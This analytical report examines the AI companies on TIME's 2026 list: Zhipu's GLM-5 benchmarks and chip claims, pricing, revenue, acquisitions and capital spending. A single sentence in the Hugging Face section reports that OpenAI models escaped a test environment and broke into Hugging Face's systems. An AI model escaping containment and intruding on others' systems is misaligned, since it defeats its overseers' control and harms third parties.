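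SWE-rebench is a better check because it uses recent bugs that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. GLM-5 scored 4.6 points below Gemini 3 Pro on it and less than a point above the older GLM-4.7. The gap with Gemini is about twice the statistical uncertainty, so it could still be luck, but GLM-5's small advantage over Gemini in fixing bugs did not carry over to new ones. The same table includes Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6, at 52.9%. The Anthropic model that TIME compared with GLM-5 already had a successor when the list was published in April.

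Zhipu's own tests also showed a weakness in longer work. When building complete websites in HTML, GLM-5 met 76% of the individual requirements, but only 39% of its sites met all of them, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 4.5. In chains of related programming tasks, it completed 52%, compared with 62% for Claude. The team attributed this to poor changes early in a chain, which can break something several steps later. The weakness matters more to a company that wants to hand over a whole project than to a programmer who checks every change.

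Outside rankings placed GLM-5 first among open-weight models, though not among all models. It scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten tests, and was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on that version of the index. It was also the top open model on LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) noted that it ranked 11th overall for text there.

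Before the official release, Zhipu had also put GLM-5 on the OpenRouter marketplace under the name Pony Alpha. According to Zhipu's preliminary count, a quarter of users guessed that it was a new Claude model, a fifth guessed DeepSeek, a tenth guessed Grok and the rest, almost half, guessed correctly. The guesses suggest that many developers thought the model was good enough to be American, but people who guess are not typical users.

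### Whether Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips

Press reports have said that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. MADBOXPC's *Z.ai desafía a OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) made a similar claim about a later model, GLM-5.2. Other reports were vaguer. The headline of James's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts amid Anthropic Fable 5* (2026) called GLM-5.2 "powered by Huawei silicon", which could refer to training, inference or both.

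The technical report supports the claim only for inference. The GLM-5 Team adapted the finished model to chips from seven Chinese makers: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. For Huawei, the team stored the experts' parameters in four bits each and most of the others in eight, so that the model fit on a single Atlas server. It also rewrote key calculations to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, in one case merging 13 small operations into one, and adapted two popular programs for running models. The team claimed that one Chinese server performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", but it did not identify the foreign chips, so readers cannot check the comparison.

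The main text does not name the chips that Zhipu used for training. During reinforcement learning, the team tried several routines for picking out the most relevant tokens, including some written in CUDA, which made training collapse after a few steps. CUDA is Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's Ascend chips do not run it directly, so Zhipu probably did at least some of this work on Nvidia chips. This is weaker evidence about the first and largest stage of training, which Zhipu could have done on different hardware.

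Later statements also count against the claim. In August TIME wrote that Zhipu was moving rapidly to Chinese chips, but the only model it named as trained on Huawei's was GLM-Image, which has 9 billion parameters. GLM-5, which is more than 80 times larger, would have been a much better example. In December *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) listed models from China Telecom, ByteDance and the delivery company Meituan as examples of training on Chinese chips, but did not mention Zhipu. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that had every reason to include GLM-5 if Zhipu had made such a claim.

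Zhipu therefore probably did not train GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, and there is no good evidence that it trained even most of the model on them. The reports may have confused GLM-5 with GLM-Image, or training with inference. Zhipu could settle the question by describing its training hardware, as China Telecom did when it broadcast the status of more than 8,000 Ascend chips live for three days.

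Training a model on Chinese chips would be a greater achievement than running one on them, because it is much harder. A single Huawei server can run a compressed copy of GLM-5, and if it breaks down, another can take over. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can hold up all of them. China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend chips to train a model with 285 billion parameters, well under half the size of GLM-5.

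Even so, TIME was right to give Zhipu credit for inference, because a company that can't run its model for customers can't sell access to it. Inference can also take a lot of computing. In August Zhipu tested another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the name Ox Alpha, and users put more than 60 trillion tokens through it. That is twice as many as Zhipu used to train GLM-5, though each token takes more computing to process in training, and much of the 60 trillion was probably repeated input. Chinese-made chips handled every request during the test, according to the company's statement in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

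Chinese chips may also have influenced the design of GLM-5. Zhipu's team noted that DeepSeek had set the number of parallel comparisons in each layer of its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and that this number did not suit other hardware. Zhipu reduced it by a third in GLM-5, so the model needs less computation to run but is no smaller.

### Earning money from free models

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT license. *智谱上线并开源GLM-5.2，适配华为昇腾、摩尔线程、沐曦等国产算力平台* (东方财富网, 2026) reported that Zhipu advertised the license as free of regional restrictions. As with Qwen, other companies can sell access to the model, so Zhipu has to make money from customers who prefer to buy directly from the developer.

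Many of these customers are programmers, who can pay per token or subscribe to the Coding Plan. Subscribers get early access to new models. For example, GLM-5.4 appeared in the plan on 23 November, hours before Zhipu formally announced it. Outside hosts can't offer the same early access because they have to wait for Zhipu to publish the weights.

Zhipu charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), an article by the state news site China.org.cn, put this at about a tenth of the price of the full GLM-5.3 and a fortieth of that of Claude Opus 4.8. At those rates, a coding agent that read 2 million tokens and wrote 50,000 while fixing a bug would cost about 33 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, a little over $3 with GLM-5.3 and about $13 with Claude, before any discount for repeated input.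 Nearly all of the money pays for reading, since the agent goes over the same files many times.

A subscription makes this cost predictable for the programmer but not for Zhipu. A subscriber who fixes two bugs a month is very profitable, while one who leaves agents running all night may cost Zhipu more than the fee. Coding is a good market for a low-cost developer because agents use so many tokens that even well-paid programmers notice the bill, but it is also difficult because customers who came for the price can easily leave for a lower one. Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek and Moonshot had already put pressure on prices before Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3-Flash.

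Zhipu also sells to companies and other organizations. 宋 listed its technology and its established business with these customers among its main strengths, and wrote that people in the industry consider it a core member of China's "national team" for large language models. That reputation probably helps Zhipu win work from government bodies and state-owned companies, which have their own reasons to prefer a model that runs on Chinese chips. These customers are also less likely than programmers to switch suppliers over a small price difference.

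### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.4

GLM-5 was Zhipu's best model when TIME judged the company, but Zhipu has replaced it several times since. GLM-5.2, released in June, can handle up to a million tokens at once. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. Zhipu also announced that it ranked first among models available worldwide on Code Arena, where users compare websites built by anonymous models. That comparison excluded a strong competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because of restrictions on it.

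GLM-5.3 followed in August, with improvements in coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. Zhipu reported a score of 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, three points above Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3-Flash, released later that month, was the first model in the series designed from the start to handle more than text. It has 300 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GLM-5, but scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Opus 4.8. If the index did not change in the meantime, Zhipu gained seven points in six months.

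The newest model, GLM-5.4, uses a design called a Loop Transformer. *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026) described it as the first Zhipu flagship to do so. A token passes through each layer of an ordinary model once, but a Loop Transformer passes it through the same group of layers several times. A group of 20 layers used three times does about as much processing as 60 separate layers, but the computer has to store only 20. The design saves memory but not calculation, so it should be useful on chips that have little memory. Zhipu rates GLM-5.4 as equal in intelligence to a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. This is hard to test, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability.

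GLM-5.4 can also understand images, and Xinhua reported that Zhipu had extended the model's coding abilities to video production, game development, 3D modeling and mechanical design. Code for these tasks produces visual results, so a model that can process images of its output should do them better.

Zhipu's lead over its closest Chinese rivals was small even in February. GLM-5 scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot moved ahead in July with Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) wrote that many observers had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Zhipu has released three models since then, but it has not clearly regained the lead. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu's management expects to release GLM-5.5 in December, with about 3 trillion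 parameters, four times as many as its current base model.

Running models on Chinese chips has also become less unusual since TIME praised Zhipu for it. On 1 December DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, along with operating data. Chi and Xu reported that one Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices. Zhipu may benefit from the software because it is open source and GLM-5 already uses DeepSeek's method for reading long texts.

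## What put the six American companies and Mistral on the list

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, whose models usually lead in capability, keep their weights private and charge for access, whereas Alibaba and Zhipu win foreign users mainly by giving models away. OpenAI reaches customers through a consumer app, Alphabet reaches them through search and phones, and Anthropic sells to programmers and businesses. The other four companies depend less on having the best model. Amazon rents out computing power, Meta owns social apps with billions of users, Mistral sells models that customers run themselves, and Hugging Face runs the website where developers share models.

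### OpenAI and the ChatGPT audience

OpenAI is most likely on the list because ChatGPT was the first AI assistant with a mass audience. OpenAI put its weekly users at 900 million in February 2026, nearly six times the number TIME gave for Doubao, and about 50 million of them paid for a subscription. At its developer conference in September, the company reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. ETC Journal's *The Global AI Power-12* (2026) cautioned that such figures come from OpenAI itself, but still considered ChatGPT's spread into daily work and study unusually fast.

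Although most users pay nothing, OpenAI was earning about $2 billion a month by the end of March. If all 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month, the American price of the standard plan, they would bring in $1 billion, half of the total. The true share depends on how many chose a cheaper plan or the $200 one. Businesses provide most of the rest by paying for staff accounts or tokens.

OpenAI therefore earned about $66 million a day, while the Doubao app earned less than $150,000 a day before ByteDance introduced subscriptions. OpenAI's figure includes sales to businesses and Doubao's does not, but even half of OpenAI's revenue would be more than 200 times Doubao's. ByteDance came close to OpenAI in audience size while still earning far less from that audience.

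OpenAI's audience has not made its position secure. After Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned employees to expect a rough period. According to The State of AI's summary, TIME's August feature on OpenAI described a year of departing executives, rogue AI agents and public backlash, and how Anthropic's strength in coding and business sales had pushed its valuation above OpenAI's. These troubles don't count against OpenAI's place on a list of influential companies, since a company can affect a billion people even in a bad year.

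### Anthropic's coding and business customers

Anthropic has far fewer consumers than OpenAI, but its customers use much more computing per person. Its best-known product for them is the coding agent Claude Code. Briefly's *The most innovative artificial intelligence companies of 2026* reported that Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months. Anthropic says Claude Code writes 70% to 90% of the company's new code. The claim is partly advertising, but Anthropic would soon notice if a tool it relied on that much were poor.

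Anthropic said in early April 2026 that its annualized revenue was more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $2 billion a month is $24 billion a year, so Anthropic may already have been ahead when TIME published its list. The comparison is uncertain because Anthropic reportedly counts the full amount that customers pay through cloud partners, while OpenAI reportedly counts only its share of what Microsoft collects.

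These customers pay much more than they would for a Chinese model. In July, a million output tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable model, $4.40 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens while repairing a shop's payment system, the output costs $5 with Fable and 44 cents with GLM-5.2. A little over three minutes of extra corrections by a programmer who costs $90 an hour would use up the saving. Input tokens widen the price gap, but on difficult work, avoiding a few mistakes can still save enough to cover it.

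For routine work, the cheaper models are better value. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models. Anthropic's revenue therefore depends on customers still having tasks for which its lead is worth paying for.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) called Anthropic the first major AI laboratory to go public. News reports agreed on the share price but not on the company's total value. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, gave the value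 at the opening price, and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a much lower value at the close.

| Moment | Share price | Reported value | Number of shares this implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the first investors | $83 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 billion | The Straits Times |
| Start of trading | $111.50 | More than $2 trillion | At least 17.9 billion | Constantin |
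| End of the first day | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18.0 billion | The Straits Times |
| End of the first day | $97 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion | Bhuiyan |

The lower value probably leaves out shares that employees and investors can claim but do not yet hold, such as those promised through stock options. Private funding rounds usually count these shares, so $1.75 trillion is more comparable to the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, according to *Top AI Companies to Watch in 2026*. By that comparison, Anthropic's value rose about 80% in six months. But Anthropic sold only about 980 million shares, or 5% of the company, and their price determined the value of the rest.

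### Alphabet: Gemini in search and on phones

In the passage Google quoted, TIME credited Alphabet with early bets on chips, cloud computing and AI research. Together, those bets let the company develop a model, run it on its own chips and put it in front of people who never decided to try an AI assistant.

People have to choose to open ChatGPT, but they can use Gemini without knowing its name when Google shows an answer written by it above the usual search links. Gemini also reaches people through Android phones. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced that future versions of Siri, the iPhone's assistant, would run on Gemini, which gives Alphabet a way to reach customers of its main competitor in phones.

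These routes make Alphabet's AI users hard to count. LatestLY's *Time100 2026* reported that more than 2 billion people a month use Alphabet's AI applications, a number that must include many who only saw an AI answer while searching. The Gemini app's user count is easier to compare with ChatGPT's. Alphabet announced in October that the app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. In his letter on TIME's lists, Jacobs used a third measure, a share of about a quarter of AI traffic. If that figure counts visits to assistants' websites, as traffic figures normally do, it misses most of Gemini's use in search and on phones.

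The figure of 350 million paid subscriptions for the first quarter of 2026 is almost certainly Google's total for all consumer subscriptions, including YouTube and online storage. World Finance's *The ‘AI-first’ CEO* attributed it to the Gemini app alone, which would mean that around half of the app's users paid, compared with about one in eighteen for ChatGPT. Similar figures, probably also wrong, are widely repeated.

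Alphabet can afford to give Gemini away because it has annual revenue of more than $400 billion, most of it from advertising. AI answers could threaten that income, since a person who gets an answer at the top of the page has less reason to click an advertisement below it. LatestLY credited AI answers with a 17% rise in search revenue over the year. The rise suggests AI answers have not yet harmed the business, but they may not have caused the rise, because search revenue was already growing before Google introduced them.

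Regulators are also paying attention to Alphabet's control of Android phones. In July Fortune reported that two new European rules for Google will change how AI assistants work on Android devices. If rival assistants get the same access to the phone's functions as Gemini has, Google will lose part of an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic can't match. Alphabet also has influence in government through a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI models for classified work, which some of its employees objected to.

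### Amazon: Trainium and the return on its investments

TIME chose Amazon because its Trainium chips power OpenAI and Anthropic, if *2026 AI Leaders & Power Shifts* summarized the entry correctly. Amazon designs the chips and rents them out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS brought in about $129 billion in 2025, mostly by renting ordinary computing and storage to other companies.

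A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large grids of numbers, which represent its weights and the text it is processing. Amazon's Trainium chips have large blocks of circuits for this kind of multiplication, and fast memory close by supplies them with data quickly. Nvidia's GPUs can do this and many other kinds of work, but the price Amazon pays for them includes Nvidia's profit. With its own chips, Amazon can charge customers less and still keep a good margin.

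Switching to Trainium is difficult because most AI developers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would need to adapt it. If Trainium were 30% cheaper, a start-up with a yearly bill of $10,000 would save $3,000, which would not pay for an engineer's time to do this. A laboratory with a yearly bill of $1 billion would save $300 million and could employ a large team. That is why two customers matter so much to Trainium, and why Amazon had good reason to invest in them.

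Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic trained and ran Claude models on Amazon's chips. On 20 April 2026, a week before TIME's list, Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

OpenAI made a similar agreement in February. ETC Journal reported that Amazon provided $50 billion of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI announced, and that OpenAI agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, measured by the electrical power the machines draw. OpenAI also reserved five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity, so Trainium makes up about two-sevenths of the total. OpenAI's commitment to Amazon's cloud grew by $100 billion over eight years.

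Spread evenly, the two commitments come to $22.5 billion a year, or about 17% of what AWS earned in 2025. The payments will probably start lower and grow as Amazon builds the data centers. Amazon gains cloud revenue, stakes in two of its most important customers and a reason for other developers to take its chips seriously.

The investor can still end up with less cash than it started with, however. Suppose Amazon invests $100 in a developer, which spends $60 of it on Amazon cloud services that cost Amazon $40 to provide. Amazon reports $60 in revenue and $20 in profit. But it has paid out $140 and received $60, so it is $80 short in cash and holds shares in the developer instead. The investment pays off only if those shares keep their value or the developer later spends money earned from its own customers on Amazon's cloud.

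Anthropic passes this test more easily than a young start-up would. Its annualized revenue in April was almost four times the $8 billion that Amazon had invested by then, so its customers could pay for much of the computing. OpenAI also has large revenue, but it needs to grow very fast to meet its commitments to several suppliers.

Like Amazon, Alphabet owns a stake in Anthropic. It also rents its own AI chips to the company, even though Claude competes with Gemini. In July Fortune reported that Anthropic and SpaceX had given Google the most profitable quarter in its history "on paper". When new investors pay more for a company's shares, earlier investors can record the increase as profit without selling, and they must record a loss if the price later falls.

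TIME's wording, at least in the summary, was slightly premature. Anthropic was already using Trainium on a large scale, but OpenAI had made its agreement only two months earlier and was probably still waiting for most of the capacity. Amazon's influence in April therefore rested partly on a forecast of which chips the next models would run on.

### Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark

Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, which about 3.6 billion people used every day. It earns nothing from cloud computing and little from AI subscriptions. It puts its Meta AI assistant into its apps, much as ByteDance uses Douyin to promote Doubao. The assistant reached 1 billion monthly users in May 2025, although many may have tried it only because a button appeared in WhatsApp.

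For years Meta was also the leading American supplier of open-weight models. It released Llama in 2023 and let most companies use later versions for free. Meta lost few sales by doing this, since it had no cloud business through which to rent the models out. Outside developers found improvements that Meta could use, and a good free model made it harder for OpenAI or Google to make Meta dependent on them.

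Llama influenced several of the other companies on the list. Two of Mistral's three founders had worked on it at Meta, and its derivatives once made up the largest family of models on Hugging Face. DeepSeek trained some of the smaller versions of its R1 model on top of Llama. Letting others build on Llama became less attractive to Meta because it was paying to develop models that competitors such as DeepSeek could improve and release under their own names.

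Llama then lost its lead. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and Qwen overtook Llama in downloads that September. Meta reorganized its AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired researchers from its rivals at great expense. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the new group introduced Muse Spark, a closed model, though Meta did not rule out releasing later versions openly.

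Chinese companies had earlier built on Llama, but Gordon reported that Meta used Qwen to help train its own model, Muse Spark. TIME published its list less than three weeks after Muse Spark came out, when few people had used it. Meta probably made the list more because of the size of its apps and the earlier influence of Llama.

Meta had also tried to buy Manus, which makes an AI agent that can carry out long tasks, such as comparing apartments or building a website, with little supervision. Manus's Chinese founders moved the business from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

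The government denied that it was closing the sector to foreigners. Li Chao of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said on 22 May that China had never required its technology companies to reject foreign investment. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) also quoted Li as saying that such investment must obey Chinese law and not harm national security. Li did not mention Manus. A government can welcome foreign investors and still forbid a particular sale, but Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American company will probably pay more attention to the veto.

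Meta could use Alibaba's Qwen model without asking the Chinese government because Alibaba had already published the weights, but it needed the government's consent to own the company Manus.

By November Meta had its own Muse agent. Fortune wrote that surprising messages from the agent were unnerving Meta's employees and raising concerns about privacy. An agent becomes more useful as it gains access to a person's messages and plans, and Meta has more of this data than almost any other company. This gives Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but also more ways to lose its users' trust.

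### Mistral: models on the customer's own machines

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is much smaller than the American model developers. In its profile for the main list, TIME said Mistral had made openness a business strategy.

If a hospital in Lyon wants a model to summarize patient records, Mistral can supply one that runs on the hospital's own servers, so the records stay inside the building. Mistral can also train the model further on French medical language and help the staff when something goes wrong. The hospital pays for the license and these services. Mistral also sells a chat assistant and access to models hosted on its own servers, but those products compete more directly with ChatGPT and Claude.

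Mistral made its name with Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone could download. It beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on benchmark tests despite being about half the size, according to Fortune (2026). This mattered to customers with their own machines, because a model half the size needs about half the memory. A month after its founding, Mistral had raised €105 million from investors including the American firm Lightspeed Venture Partners and former Google chief Eric Schmidt. By that December it was valued at more than €2 billion.

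Mistral's influence comes mostly from being the European company that governments and large businesses can choose when they do not want to depend on an American or Chinese supplier. Its size alone would not justify its place on TIME's list. Chief executive Arthur Mensch put the company's annualized revenue at more than $400 million in February 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier, but OpenAI earned more than $400 million in six days. By August Mistral had raised about $4 billion in total and was worth roughly $23 billion, while Anthropic was worth more than 40 times as much.

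European customers have practical reasons for this preference. The 2018 CLOUD Act allows American authorities to demand data from American providers even when the data is stored in Europe. A foreign government could also make a supplier cut off service during a dispute, and a military customer needs to know that its software would keep working. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, and the French armed forces agreed in January 2026 to use Mistral's models.

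Running a model locally does not require a European supplier. The hospital in Lyon could download Qwen for free, and its records would be as safe from Alibaba as from Mistral, provided that the software around the model sent nothing out. Mistral adds support, a company that the hospital can sue under European law, and freedom from suspicion about Chinese models. It gives customers independence from foreign suppliers for the model but not for the hardware, since its models normally run on Nvidia's chips.

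### Hugging Face: a library for other companies' models

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. TIME most likely chose it because developers of open-weight models almost everywhere use its website, the Hub. Nvidia told Fortune and other news outlets that Hugging Face had 18 million individual users and 200,000 business clients by September 2026.

A developer who releases a model on the Hub uploads its weights and a page describing what it does, how to run it and what the license allows. Other people can search for models by task or size, try some in a browser and download the files. If they improve a model, they can upload their version with a link to the original. Hugging Face also hosts training data and small demonstration programs.

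The company's software is as important as the storage. Its free Transformers library lets organizations use existing models instead of paying to develop their own, according to Contrary Research. Models differ in their internal design, so a programmer would normally have to write new code for each one, but the library already contains that code. An organization that has built a program around one model can often try another by changing the model's name in one line, and the library then fetches the files from the Hub.

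Most of this is free, and Hugging Face earns money from businesses that need more. It sells private storage with controls over who can see each model, and rents out computers so that customers can run models without managing the machines. Banks, for example, use the paid service, Enterprise Hub, to keep open-source financial models on their own secure clouds, according to Dynamic Business. Model developers do not share in the income. Eric Hartford, who made a popular model called Dolphin, told Fortune that he would be rich if he had received a dollar for each download.

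Nvidia agreed to pay $12,930,300,000 for Hugging Face in September. The amount appears to be a joke, since 129303 is the number computers use for the hugging-face emoji. It comes to about $720 per user, and most users pay nothing, so Nvidia was hardly buying the company for its current sales. Hugging Face was valued at $4.5 billion in 2023. It reportedly turned down an Nvidia investment in 2025 that would have valued it at $7 billion, because the founders wanted to remain independent.

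Amazon's Trainium helps explain why Nvidia was willing to pay so much more a year later. Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips so they can buy fewer of Nvidia's. Companies that download open-weight models usually have no chips of their own and need to buy or rent them, so Nvidia benefits when more companies download such models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, hopes Nvidia's support will help the site reach 100 million users within a few years. The site had also become better known in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems, as Fortune reported.

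Chinese developers depend on the Hub to reach users abroad. When Zhipu publishes a GLM model there, a programmer in Brazil can find it beside its American competitors, read what others think of it and run it with familiar software. Volunteers often convert the weights into smaller files for ordinary computers within days. Zhipu could offer the model on its own website or on Alibaba's ModelScope, but fewer foreign developers would look for it there, and many companies' programs fetch models from Hugging Face automatically. The dependence is unusual because people in mainland China generally can't open the site without bypassing the country's internet controls.

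Hugging Face needs the Chinese models too, since they account for a large share of its downloads. An American ban could force the company to remove them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against a ban in July, calling models such as Kimi "excellent", Fortune reported. He had a commercial reason, since companies in America and abroad run many Chinese models on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia's interests align less with those of the Chinese developers on hardware. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will remain an open platform and that customers will not need Nvidia chips to use it. Hartford doubts this will be enough, because the Transformers library determines which models are easy to run and its new owner profits when they run best on Nvidia's chips. Even without excluding Huawei's Ascend chips, the library's programmers could fix problems on Nvidia's hardware first, and a foreign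 company that wanted to run GLM on Ascend would have to wait or do the work itself.

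## The spending, chips and electricity behind the ten companies

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital assets in 2026. That is about $18 billion a month, more than the $12.9 billion Nvidia paid for Hugging Face. Alphabet and Meta are spending on a similar scale, and ByteDance and Alibaba are spending much less. The other five companies mostly use computing capacity that others have built. Spending on data centers lets a company train larger models and serve more people, but only if it can also get chips and electricity.

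### What each company spends

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all forecast higher capital expenditure in October than they had in January, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Together with Microsoft, the three planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Some of this spending has little to do with AI, since Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

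ByteDance is private and publishes no forecast, so its figures come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Its first budget for 2026 was about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion). Caixin reported that more than half was for chips, 20 billion yuan for improving and applying language models, and 5 billion yuan for research and hiring. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). The increase was partly due to higher memory chip prices, so some of it bought no extra computing.

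Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gave a much higher figure for the same year, up to $70 billion. The two figures may cover different things, or ByteDance may have been discussing a further increase. In November, 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) still described $70 billion as the most ByteDance might invest, and gave no period for it.

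Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (then $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. It invested 126 billion yuan in the financial year to March 2026, mostly in these areas, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. It spent another 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion) in the following three months, according to Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-written digest of an article about a report by the credit rating agency Moody's. If it kept spending at the latest rate, Alibaba would pass 380 billion yuan in about two years instead of three.

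On 23 August, Alibaba announced a sale of new shares worth HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) to help pay for this. The sale would cover roughly three months of capital expenditure at Alibaba's latest rate. Some Chinese headlines gave the amount as 80 billion without a currency, but 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) put it at about $10 billion, which matches Hong Kong dollars rather than yuan, since 80 billion yuan would be about $12 billion.

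| Company | Amount for 2026 | Type of figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Company guidance | D'Innocenzio; Fitzgerald |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Company guidance | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Company guidance | Fitzgerald |
| ByteDance | Over $30 billion; up to $70 billion discussed | Press estimates | Feng; Bloomberg |
| Alibaba | About $40 billion | Four times the company's result for April to June | Caixin Global |
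| OpenAI | Gap | Nearest equivalent: $12.5 billion a year on average in added commitments to Amazon's cloud | |
| Anthropic | Gap | Nearest equivalent: over $10 billion a year on average committed to Amazon's cloud | |
| Zhipu | Gap | Nearest equivalent: about $5 billion raised in September | 凤凰网科技 |
| Mistral | Gap | | |
| Hugging Face | Gap | Part of Nvidia since September | |

The amounts for OpenAI and Anthropic far understate their totals, because both also buy computing from other suppliers. Adding these amounts to Amazon's would also count some computing twice, because when Amazon builds a data center and rents it to Anthropic, the construction is Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent is Anthropic's running cost.

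### How the companies pay

Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion in 2026, up from about $65 billion in 2025. It expected the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reported a similar Chinese total of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) for 13 listed companies, from the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium put China's AI construction at 15% to 20% of the American level.

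This is probably a little low, because ByteDance has no listed shares and so can't be among Rhodium's 13 companies. Adding $30 billion to $70 billion for ByteDance would bring the Chinese total to between 22% and 27% of Moody's American total. Chinese companies have narrowed the gap in relative terms. BOFIT cited an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies outspent them about tenfold in 2025. In dollars, though, they are still falling behind. Amazon alone is spending $92 billion more than last year, about as much as the whole increase Moody's expected in China.

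Even at the American companies, AI spending is reducing free cash flow, the money left from the business after capital expenditure. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, and Meta's fell by 91% in the second quarter, to $784 million. But Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in a year, to $46 billion a quarter.

Chinese companies earn much less from AI. Rhodium found that revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure. China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report together. Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu now have negative cash flows. Start-ups also have fewer investors, since private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion last year, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can’t afford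 to train the largest models."

ByteDance is in a stronger position. It earned a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025, although The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported a small decline in the first half of 2026. Its profit margin has fallen from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7%. Banks are still keen to lend to it. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reported that they offered more than $30 billion for a loan that began at $20 billion. ByteDance will pay 0.68 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, down from 0.85 on its previous foreign loan.

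### How money becomes computing

Before a company can produce tokens for users, it has to order chips, often long in advance, because few factories can make advanced processors and memory. It also needs a building with enough cooling, and either a connection to the electricity grid or its own power plant. Technicians then install the chips in servers, link the servers with fast networks and load a model onto them.

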